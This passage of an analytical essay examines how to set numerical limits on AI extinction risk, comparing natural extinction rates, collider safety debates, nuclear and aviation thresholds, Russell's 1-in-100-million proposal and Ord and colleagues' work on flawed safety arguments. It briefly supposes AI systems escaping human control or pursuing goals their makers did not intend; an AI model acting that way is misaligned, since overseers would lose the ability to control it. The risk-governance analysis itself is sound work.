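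For his strictest limit, Kent also counts future generations. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, then extinction now would prevent about 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the number of people who would die immediately, so the limit falls from 10^−15 to 10^−22 a year. Kent presents this calculation as crude and controversial. It depends on whether it is a harm that people never come to exist, and to whom.

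The asteroid test allows a million times as much risk as the limit from radiation rules, and 10 trillion times as much as the limit that includes future people. Each limit follows fairly directly from its starting point, so the main disagreement is over whether to start from natural risks or from the risks people allow each other to impose.

### Replies to Kent

Kent records several replies from colleagues, the most obvious being that his limits ignore benefits, without which no risk is worth taking. He agrees that basic physics is valuable and that an experiment might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, with a probability that need not be small compared with 10^−15. But he thinks that people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC have already taken its benefits into account. He adds that benefits could show only that a risk is justified, whereas Brookhaven's defenders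 had claimed that the risk was negligible.

Another objection is that such limits would make progress impossible. Kent answers that regulators already work with risks of 1 in a million, and that more research before RHIC started, perhaps including a cautious series of smaller experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bound on the estimated risk. He would reconsider if someone showed that nobody could apply the policy consistently.

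This reply is stronger than Kent allows. To show that a risk is below 10^−22 a year, an analyst would have to be extraordinarily sure of the argument, and at Castle Bravo experts in a similar field made a large mistake. Hut and Rees's figure of 2 × 10^−36 is small enough, but it relies on past natural collisions having been harmless, and no observer would have survived a fatal one. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, which corrects for this, is 10^−12, still 1,000 times too weak to meet even Kent's 10^−15. A regulator who took Kent's strictest figure literally could probably approve only activities so close to natural ones that their safety would hardly be in question.

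Some colleagues also argued that people value things besides survival and happily take risks for pleasure, so perhaps the species should take risks too. Kent replies that saving lives is the value people share most widely, and that nobody has built a consensus around an alternative. He concludes that scientists and the public should agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

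### Background radiation and nuclear safety goals

Regulators have used comparisons with natural risk most in radiation protection. Rocks, food, cosmic rays and radon gas expose the average person to about 2.4 millisieverts of radiation a year. The millisievert measures dose by the harm it is likely to do. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends limiting the public's additional dose from regulated activities to 1 millisievert a year. In 1990 it supported this limit partly by comparing it with the natural dose excluding radon, which is about 1 millisievert a year and at least twice that in some places. People rarely avoid living somewhere because its natural dose is higher.

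In this system, comparison with the natural dose is not enough to make an exposure acceptable. An activity that exposes people to radiation must first do more good than harm, and its operators must then keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even when they are already below the limit. The UK waste rules similarly set one figure that operators must not exceed and a lower one that they must work towards. They also set a separate limit for rare natural events that could release the waste, so operators are still responsible for the risk that an earthquake breaks open a store.

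The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. One is that a nearby resident's risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The other applies the same fraction to the risk of dying from cancer. The goals come to about 1 in 2 million a year for early death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. People sometimes cite them as limits relative to background risk. That background is not natural, since most accidental deaths come from road crashes, falls and other hazards of modern life.

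The goals were also designed for the few people who live near a plant. If 1,000 people each faced a 1 in 2 million yearly risk, one would die every 2,000 years on average. If everyone in a world of 8 billion faced the same yearly risk from extinction, the average would be 4,000 deaths a year, which is 8 million times as many, although each person would be equally protected. Ziosi and colleagues note that some recent proposals for managing AI risk adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Those methods may transfer well, but a limit on individual risk doesn't carry over to a hazard that could kill everyone at once.

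### The critique of natural standards

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues examined "natural standards" as one of several ways to decide how much risk to accept. They grouped these with other methods based on the past, such as inferring acceptable risk from what people already tolerate. All of these methods rest on the assumption that the existing balance of risks is a good guide to what it should be.

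Natural standards are practical because a regulator can limit a pollutant to its natural level without knowing exactly how much harm each dose does. But they ignore benefits, so a life-saving medicine and a cosmetic that exposed people to the same substance would face the same limit. They are also of little use for new hazards. A synthetic chemical that never existed in nature has a natural level of zero, so a regulator must either ban it or compare it with a natural substance, and the standard provides no basis for choosing which one.

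Extinction risk seems to avoid this last difficulty, because the outcome is the same whether an asteroid or a machine causes it. The probability of extinction is a common unit, as the millisievert is for radiation. Regulators can measure radiation doses from a reactor and from granite with the same instruments, but they have no equivalent way to measure a new technology's chance of killing everyone. They may therefore end up comparing a natural rate based on craters or fossils with an estimate like Compton's.

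### When people have accepted a natural comparison

Physicists accepted natural collisions as evidence about collider safety because cosmic rays had already produced nearly the same events in far greater numbers. Critics disputed how close the match was, and the evidence was weaker where they could identify a difference, such as how fast a strangelet would be moving once produced.

Radiation regulators accepted natural exposure as a rough guide for limiting added doses. They could measure natural and added doses in the same unit, the added dose was similar in size to the differences in natural exposure that people already lived with, and other rules still required operators to justify and reduce it. An international body had also worked out the limits before any plant applied for a licence.

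The asteroid test had none of these supports. Officials discussed it after physicists had calculated RHIC's limits, when it could help justify a project they wanted to go ahead. Brookhaven's public case relied instead on the physics and on the survival of the Moon and stars.

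## Numbers proposed for AI and where they come from

Stuart Russell has repeatedly proposed that the risk of extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. Some writers trace this number to asteroids and others to nuclear power. Russell himself refers to both, but the number doesn't follow directly from either.

### Russell's two reference points

Russell made the asteroid comparison in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer also quotes him as saying that nothing he had heard from company leaders suggested the real risk was close to 1 in 100 million. On 30 April 2026 the judge ruled that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe at the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

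He explained the number more fully on a podcast released two days after the testimony, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The reasoning went as follows:

- People accept about a 1 in a million chance per year that a nuclear plant will melt down, and some plants get down to 1 in 10 million.
- Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so its probability should be far lower. Russell and his host, Steven Bartlett, got as far as 1 in 100 billion or 1 in a trillion.
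- Nature already imposes a background risk, however. Russell put the risk from giant asteroids at between 1 in 500 million and 1 in a billion a year.
- He looked for a value between the best nuclear plants and the asteroids, and settled on 1 in 100 million.

Other reports contain only part of this argument. Whitworth's interview from the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him arguing from nuclear power alone. If 1 in 10 million a year is acceptable for a meltdown, he said, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He made the nuclear comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026 (Mint, 2026). He also gave a talk in Munich, and Koch's column about it, *Germansplaining*, mentions both comparisons but ties the 1 in 100 million figure to asteroids.

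| Occasion | Limit on extinction risk from AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony, 2 December 2025 | 1 in 100 million a year | Asteroids and other background risks |
| Podcast, 4 December 2025 | 1 in 100 million a year | Nuclear plants and giant asteroids |
| Whitworth's interview, December 2025 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | Nuclear meltdown at 1 in 10 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No figure reported | European nuclear plants at 1 in 10 million |
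| Munich talk | 1 in 100 million | Asteroids, with nuclear meltdown at 1 in a million as an example of a risk people accept |

### Whether the number follows

By Russell's own figures, his limit is five to ten times the risk from giant asteroids. It therefore does not meet the standard he had set in his testimony, that AI should pose no more than the background risk.

The asteroid figures are questionable too. On the podcast he mentioned perhaps half a dozen past extinction-level events, without saying over what period, and then gave a rate of 1 in 500 million a year. Six events in the past 500 million years would be a rate of about 1 in 83 million a year, six times his figure and close to the limit he settled on.

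Scaling the nuclear limit by the number of deaths gives a much stricter limit for AI. Russell said on the podcast that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster may have killed tens of thousands of people through radiation. If a typical meltdown killed 20,000 people, extinction would kill 400,000 times as many. Reducing the limit in proportion would take it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 4 trillion a year, near the figure he and Bartlett first reached. His final figure is only ten times stricter than the one for the best nuclear plants.

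So the asteroids loosened Russell's limit. Following his reasoning, one could argue that there is little point in reducing the risk from AI to 1 in 4 trillion when nature exposes everyone to a far larger one. Kent criticised this argument, known as the argument of dominant risk, in the case of colliders. With 8 billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 100 million a year means an average of 80 deaths a year, and Kent would call a risk negligible only if the average were well below one.

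Russell's number is best understood as a judgement, since he picked a round figure between two others. It may still be sensible, because it is a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for all natural hazards. If Ord is right, adding it would hardly change the total risk.

### Proof of safety

Russell emphasizes developers' burden of proof as much as the number. On the podcast he said he would not ban anything, but would require developers to show that the risk of "extinction or loss of control" is below 1 in 100 million a year. This requirement covers more than his asteroid comparison, which applies only to extinction.

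Russell models his proposal on how nuclear operators demonstrate safety. They analyse a plant's components, backup systems, monitors and operating procedures, and calculate the chance that enough of them fail at once. According to Russell, the early plants had a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and operators cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over several decades, with a mathematical analysis at every stage. He says AI companies reply that they don't know how to do this for their own systems, so there should be no rule requiring it.

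The reply is a poor argument against having a rule, but the difficulty it raises is real. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times to find its failure rate, then combine the rates for pumps, valves and sensors into a figure for the whole plant. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for a large AI system. If regulators enforced Russell's limit today, no developer could show that it met the limit, whatever the true risk was. Russell would probably accept that consequence, since he thinks safe systems need a different design.

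### The Compton constant and limits per model

Max Tegmark wants AI companies, before they build an all-powerful AI, to calculate the probability that it would escape human control. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the story of Arthur Compton and the atomic bomb. In Buck's account, Compton had both a calculated chance of disaster and a maximum of three in a million to compare it with. Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the danger and doesn't set a limit. In 2025 he put it at about 90%, which would exceed any limit that anyone has proposed, so he had no need to choose one.

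The proposal for guaranteed safe AI, of which Russell and Tegmark are both co-authors, also leaves the number open, for collective deliberation to settle.

Some writers on forums have suggested a limit for each model instead of each year, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model. This suits decisions about whether to release a system, but the total risk depends on how many systems developers release. If companies around the world released 30 such models a year, and each carried the full 1 in 10,000 risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 330 a year, or 26% over a century. That yearly risk would be 42 times the loosest bound on the natural extinction rate. A limit per model could match a natural rate only if somebody also capped the number of models or divided a yearly risk limit among them.

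### Risk thresholds in other industries

Koessler and colleagues looked at how other industries set numerical limits and found that the units vary widely. US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A plane that stayed in the air all year would be allowed about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. The strictest figure Russell gave Whitworth was also 1 in a billion, but per year, so for a system that never switches off it is almost 9,000 times stricter than the aviation rule.

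UK nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle, which engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), takes account of costs and benefits but doesn't let them override the upper limit. Critics say it is vague and discourages innovation.

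The numbers proposed for AI largely leave out costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Russell's comparison with nuclear power relies on the answers that nuclear regulators reached for electricity. Someone could argue for a looser limit than the one for power stations if they expect advanced AI to cure most diseases, or a stricter one if they expect it mainly to cause mass unemployment.

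Expected deaths can also help to decide how much effort to spend on reducing extinction risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation doesn't provide a maximum tolerable risk, because it favours further reduction whatever the starting level.

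### Using a threshold without a reliable estimate

Koessler and colleagues favoured risk thresholds but advised companies not to base decisions on them alone. A company could use a threshold directly, by estimating a new model's risk and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, to work out which capabilities should trigger extra safety measures. In the indirect method, the company chooses a maximum risk, maps the routes by which a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the maximum.

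Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in a million yearly chance that its model helps someone kill a million people with a biological weapon, and that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone with the necessary money and intent will try, using the model. The chance that the model turns a failed attempt into a successful one must then be less than 1 in 10,000. Testers could compare how far people get with and without the model, and the company would set its capability threshold where that chance reaches 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and the chance of an attempt would be hard to estimate, but evidence could inform each step.

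A threshold has some advantages even when the estimates are rough. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where the risk is highest. Without a threshold, a company's rules may be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues noticed that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can lead to either mistake.

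The main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. A numerical limit may also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. That incentive would be strongest for extinction, because experience could not disprove a company's claim of a 1 in 200 million annual risk until it was too late. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. They think regulators should eventually choose the risk limits because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

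### What companies and governments have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so it could keep its promise without naming a probability. The following month, Koessler and colleagues reported that companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

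Companies have since published safety frameworks, but these contain few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for how well it sets a risk tolerance. The developer's framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it and promises to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that is. It has no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, which is the risk that Russell's number is mostly about. The evaluation recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, preferably as a probability and an amount of damage or number of lives. It also notes that a company building these systems already accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down.

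Little had changed by September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes thresholds for AI as still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". One common test is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Such uplift is a real danger, but the test includes no figure that two inspectors could use to settle a disagreement about whether a model had met it.

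The European Union's AI Act also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It requires measures against the largest risks from general-purpose models to be proportionate to their severity and probability, and it requires the risk that remains in "high-risk" systems, a separate legal category, to be "judged to be acceptable". The Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations is the amount of training above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and it does not measure the probability of a disaster.

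Technical standards are no more specific. Ziosi and colleagues note that international standards for AI risk management mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Their April 2026 review deliberately offers no solution to the open problem of choosing criteria for acceptable risk. None of these commitments, company frameworks, legal provisions or standards gives a maximum probability of catastrophe, so a regulator who adopted 1 in 100 million or any other figure would be setting a precedent.

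### Published estimates of AI risk

Public discussion often compares Russell's limit with the risk estimates of people who build AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of these estimates in September, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, gave his own. The table adds others from Whitworth and Mint.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period |
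|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Not stated |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, by December 2025 | 10% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Not stated |
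| Unnamed engineers, as Russell reported them in February 2026 | 60% to 70% | Extinction or catastrophe | Not stated |

These figures do not all refer to the same outcome. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people would survive, but on the podcast Russell described the figure as a risk of extinction. In New Delhi he spoke of companies saying they have a 25% chance of killing every person on Earth. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discussed a 1% probability of disaster on The Diary Of A CEO, he included the rise of a worldwide dictator as well as extinction.

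In the testimony, as quoted by PC Gamer, Russell attributed the 25% to the economist Daron Acemoglu. On the podcast two days later, he attributed it to Dario Amodei, as Axios and Whitworth do. The two similar names were probably confused in the testimony.

Only Hubinger's estimate has a time span, so the others can't be converted to a yearly rate without further assumptions. Its 10% risk over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit and about 150 times the loosest bound on the natural extinction rate. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years, or about 1 in 15 a year, as a view that some circles would not consider extreme.

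Russell's statements of the gap range from 100,000 times to 50 million times. Much of the spread comes from comparing a yearly limit with estimates that don't specify a period. The factor of 10 million in Koch's column is a 10% risk divided by 1 in 100 million, as though the 10% applied every year. The range Russell gave Whitworth, 100,000 to a million, fits a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Correcting the arithmetic narrows the gap, but not by enough to matter, since even 10% over a century is 100,000 times his limit.

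The AI estimates are the weaker side of the comparison. Russell called the 25% a "seat of the pants guess", and Axios explains that inside an AI company a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Other experts are less worried about the near future. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". But AI would meet Russell's limit only if every estimate in the table were too high by a factor of at least 100,000.

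### What the public would accept

In his testimony, Russell presented 1 in 100 million as the risk that "the human race would accept as reasonable". That is a claim about public opinion, but he supported it with comparisons rather than a survey. On the podcast he mentioned polls in which perhaps 80% of people did not want superintelligent machines, but those polls were about whether to build such systems at all. Someone might oppose superintelligence because of unemployment and still accept a risk of 1 in a million if the benefits were large enough.

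Axios makes a similar comparison, arguing that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely right, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, and most people have no practical experience of telling such small probabilities apart. A useful survey would have to name the outcome, the period and the expected benefits, and express the risk in a form people could grasp, such as the number of centuries before a disaster would be likely. Koessler and colleagues suggest public consultation as one way to involve people in the choice, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on its safety goals in 1983 as a precedent.

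## Turning a natural rate into a limit for an AI system

A developer who wanted to meet a ceiling such as Russell's 1 in 100 million a year would first have to know how much of that risk one system may contribute. If the ceiling applies to AI as a whole, every system in the world shares it. The safety specification for a guaranteed safe system needs a limit for that system alone, over a stated period. Deriving that limit from a natural extinction rate takes a few lines of arithmetic, but someone has to choose every number used.

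### A worked limit

Suppose a regulator makes these choices:

- The natural rate is 1 in a million a year.
- All AI together may add a tenth of that, or 1 in 10 million a year.
- The world has 100 deployed systems that could plausibly cause human extinction, and they share the allowance equally, so each may pose a risk of 1 in a billion a year.
- The limit covers ten years of operation, so each system may pose a total risk of 1 in 100 million over that time.

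In one line:

limit per system = natural rate × AI's share × years / number of systems = 10^−6 × 0.1 × 10 / 100 = 10^−8

Aviation regulators set their limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour in much the same way. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from the accident record. If 10% of accidents come from faults in aircraft systems, such faults cause about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours. Regulators aimed for fewer than one. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of 1 in a billion.

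But in aviation the starting point was a count of past accidents, and the 10% was an estimate of the share that had a particular cause. The tenth given to AI in the example is only a judgement about how much extra risk to permit. The table varies one choice at a time.

| Choice changed | Limit per system per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| Natural rate of 1 in 14,000, the loosest survival bound | 1 in 14 million |
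| Natural rate of 1 in a billion, for large asteroids alone | 1 in a trillion |
| AI may add as much risk as nature | 1 in 100 million |
| AI may add a thousandth of nature's risk | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5 systems | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 systems | 1 in 100 billion |

A limit based on natural risk could allow each system a yearly chance of ending humanity as high as 1 in 70,000, with all the loosest choices, or as low as 1 in 10,000 trillion, with all the strictest.

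A natural extinction rate of one in a million per year is close to the corrected rates for extinct hominins and equal to Ord's estimate for all natural hazards. It may be too high for people today, who are safer from drought and local rivals than those hominins were.

No evidence favours limiting AI's risk to a tenth of the natural extinction rate rather than a half or a hundredth. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other technologies also add to the risk, and if ten technologies were each allowed a tenth of the natural rate, their combined risk would equal that rate.

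Dividing the total allowance equally among 100 systems works even if the systems have the same flaws, because the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But that sum leaves out catastrophes caused by interactions between systems that would each be harmless alone, so a careful regulator would reserve part of the allowance for those.

It is also unclear what counts as one AI system. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers adapt and reuse frontier models in many sectors, and that there is no standard way to define a system's boundaries. A model used in a thousand products might count as one system or as a thousand. If each product were allowed a risk of 1 in a billion, together they would use up the whole natural rate.

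Rocket launch regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but launch operators could now accept more risk from one danger if they reduced another. A single limit for all of a company's AI systems would likewise let the company accept more risk from one system if it reduced the risk from another, and the company could not raise its total allowance by relabelling one system as ten.

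Multiplying a yearly limit by ten years can allow too much risk when developers replace their systems quickly. Suppose that each system has a ten-year allowance of 1 in 100 million, uses all of it in one year, and is then replaced by a successor with a fresh allowance. With 100 systems in use at any time, the yearly risk would be 1 in a million, which is ten times what the regulator intended. A short period can miss harms that take longer to develop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

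### The limits in expected deaths

Multiplying each yearly risk by 8 billion people gives the average number of deaths it implies.

| Yearly extinction risk | What it is | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Near-certain bound from our species' survival | about 550,000 |
| 1 in 87,000 | Modest-confidence bound from our species' survival | about 92,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 | Bound from the survival of *Homo* | about 9,200 |
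| 1 in a million | Natural rate in the worked example | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | All AI in the worked example | 800 |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's limit | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | One system in the worked example | 8 |

(The first row uses the unrounded rate of 6.9 in 100,000.)

These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, nobody dying or everybody dying, and they leave out future generations. They still show how much the expected death toll depends on which natural-rate figure a regulator picks. An AI industry that reached the loosest bound would impose a risk equivalent to an average of 550,000 deaths a year.

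Regulators often treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total toll, so they might not accept 800 deaths a year from a technology that billions use, even though governments license cars, which kill far more. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear rule, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 10^−5/N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. The worked example allows an AI system the same probability of killing everyone.

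Extending the Dutch formula to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10^−23 a year. The formula was not written with extinction in mind, and nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit. Other industries don't offer a clear alternative, because their limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year.

### Why an upper bound cannot serve as an allowance

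If the oldest known human fossils were only 20,000 years old and everything else about the world were the same, the survival formula would give a bound of 1 in 8,700 a year instead of 1 in 87,000. A regulator who allowed AI a tenth of the bound would then permit a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year instead of 1 in 870,000. Companies could impose ten times the risk because people knew less about their past, even though AI would be no safer and asteroids would be no more common.

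In 2017, researchers dated the Moroccan fossil to 315,000 years ago. Counting human history from that date lowers the bound on the natural extinction rate by more than a third. If an AI limit had depended on the bound, a system that met the limit before the fossil was dated could have failed it afterwards.

The problem arises because a cautious estimate is high for a technology's risk but low for the natural rate. Kent says that someone who has only an upper bound on a new technology's risk should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were equal to that bound, which is the worst case. When a natural rate sets the allowance, the worst case is the lowest rate that fits the evidence, because the allowance then increases the natural rate by a larger proportion.

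Humanity's 200,000 years of survival set no lower limit on the natural extinction rate, because a rate of zero fits that record better than any other. A lower limit would have to come from known hazards, whose lethality we can only guess, or from the fossil record of other species.

Correcting for survivorship bias also moves the AI limit in the wrong direction, by loosening it. If observers appear through a single chance step, as in the first model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a limit tied to the modest-confidence bound could loosen by about 60% using their rounded figures, or 69% using the exact formula. If AI were allowed the whole bound, average deaths would rise from about 92,000 a year to 155,000. The near-certain bound would loosen by only 20%.

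The correction makes sense for the question Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked, which was whether nature might be more dangerous than it looks. A regulator who used it to set a risk allowance would let AI developers impose more risk because we are unsure how lucky our ancestors were.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Now suppose that the limit is settled at 1 in a billion a year, and a developer proves mathematically that its system meets it. The system's risk could still be much higher, because the proof may rest on a mistake. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

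P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The developer's proof gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues work through a case where this is 1 in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were:

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

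The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the proof. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so tightening the proof to 1 in a trillion would barely reduce the total. In the worked example, one such system would pose as much risk as the entire natural rate. A hundred would pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is higher than even the loosest survival bound.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The argument that supernovae limit the danger from the RHIC collider has about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3%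 chance of containing an error.

Ord and colleagues also point to a flaw in the RHIC safety case. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that survivors would see a safe past however dangerous such collisions were. Thomas has since argued that this selection effect needs no correction. If he is right, the mistake was in the correction instead, and either way there is reason to be cautious about relying on arguments of this kind.

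#### Where a proof about AI could fail

Ord and colleagues separate three ways in which an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain an error. The chance that the argument is sound is then the product of three probabilities:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

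For a guaranteed safe AI system, the proof corresponds to the calculation and the world model to the model. If computer checking cuts the chance of an error in the proof to 1 in a billion, but the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate and the world model a 1 in 100 chance, the whole argument has about a 1.1% chance of failing. Better proof-checking would barely reduce that.

Theories can fail for reasons that nobody at the time could have modeled. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which scientists had not yet discovered.

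The other unknown, P(X|not A), is probably a bigger problem for AI than it was for colliders. Physicists had good reasons to think that colliders were harmless even if one safety argument failed. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to claim, without a substantial argument, that the chance of disaster given a flaw in the LHC's safety case was below 0.15%. That was the limit if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed.

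People want proofs about advanced AI because they fear that systems without them could be very dangerous. If a proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a system with a flawed proof had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit the proof was supposed to guarantee.

#### Objections

Doubt about an argument can just as easily lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, and if the estimate is 10%, a small chance of error makes almost no difference. But doubt about an estimate of 1 in a billion tends to raise it, because nearly any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be vastly greater than that.

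A more worrying objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection for AI and finds it irrelevant, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works against someone who dismisses AI risk altogether, but it doesn't help a developer who has to show that a safe system's risk is below 1 in a billion.

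Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that a report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million still raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

#### What a developer could do instead

Independent arguments can greatly reduce the second term. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the second term falls to 1 in a billion, and the total is about 2 in a billion.

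The analysis of black holes at the LHC used three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one was wrong. Physics suggests that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced equally dangerous ones naturally. If that were also wrong, the survival of dense old stars shows that black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

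Truly independent safety arguments are hard to produce, however. Kent notes that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about RHIC overlapped, because the astronomical limits relied on some of the same physics. Two safety arguments from one AI company could easily rely on the same model of the world. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They also suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents, a check that would be possible for some AI failures.

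Regulators can also set requirements without a probability when nobody can calculate a credible one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) generally calls for an analysis of how likely failures are. But it exempts cabin safety equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. For that equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

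### The best case for the anchor

Despite these problems, a natural rate has advantages as an anchor if the regulator uses a cautious estimate of the rate and not an upper bound. In the worked example, AI raises the yearly risk from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million, so the chance of extinction over a century rises from 0.01% to 0.011%. Anyone who isn't troubled by the original risk has little reason to worry about the increase.

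If natural hazards were the only danger, an extinction rate of 1 in a million per year would give humanity another million years on average. Taking a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction once would shorten that average by about five weeks, while taking it every year forever would shorten it by about 9%.

This also gives a reason for the tolerable risk to depend on the natural rate. If natural dangers were ten times worse, humanity's average future would be 100,000 years, and a one-off AI risk ten times as large would shorten it by the same five weeks. But this reason applies only to the true rate, since a looser upper bound on that rate doesn't shorten the future. It also doesn't account for people now alive, who would face ten times the risk from AI.

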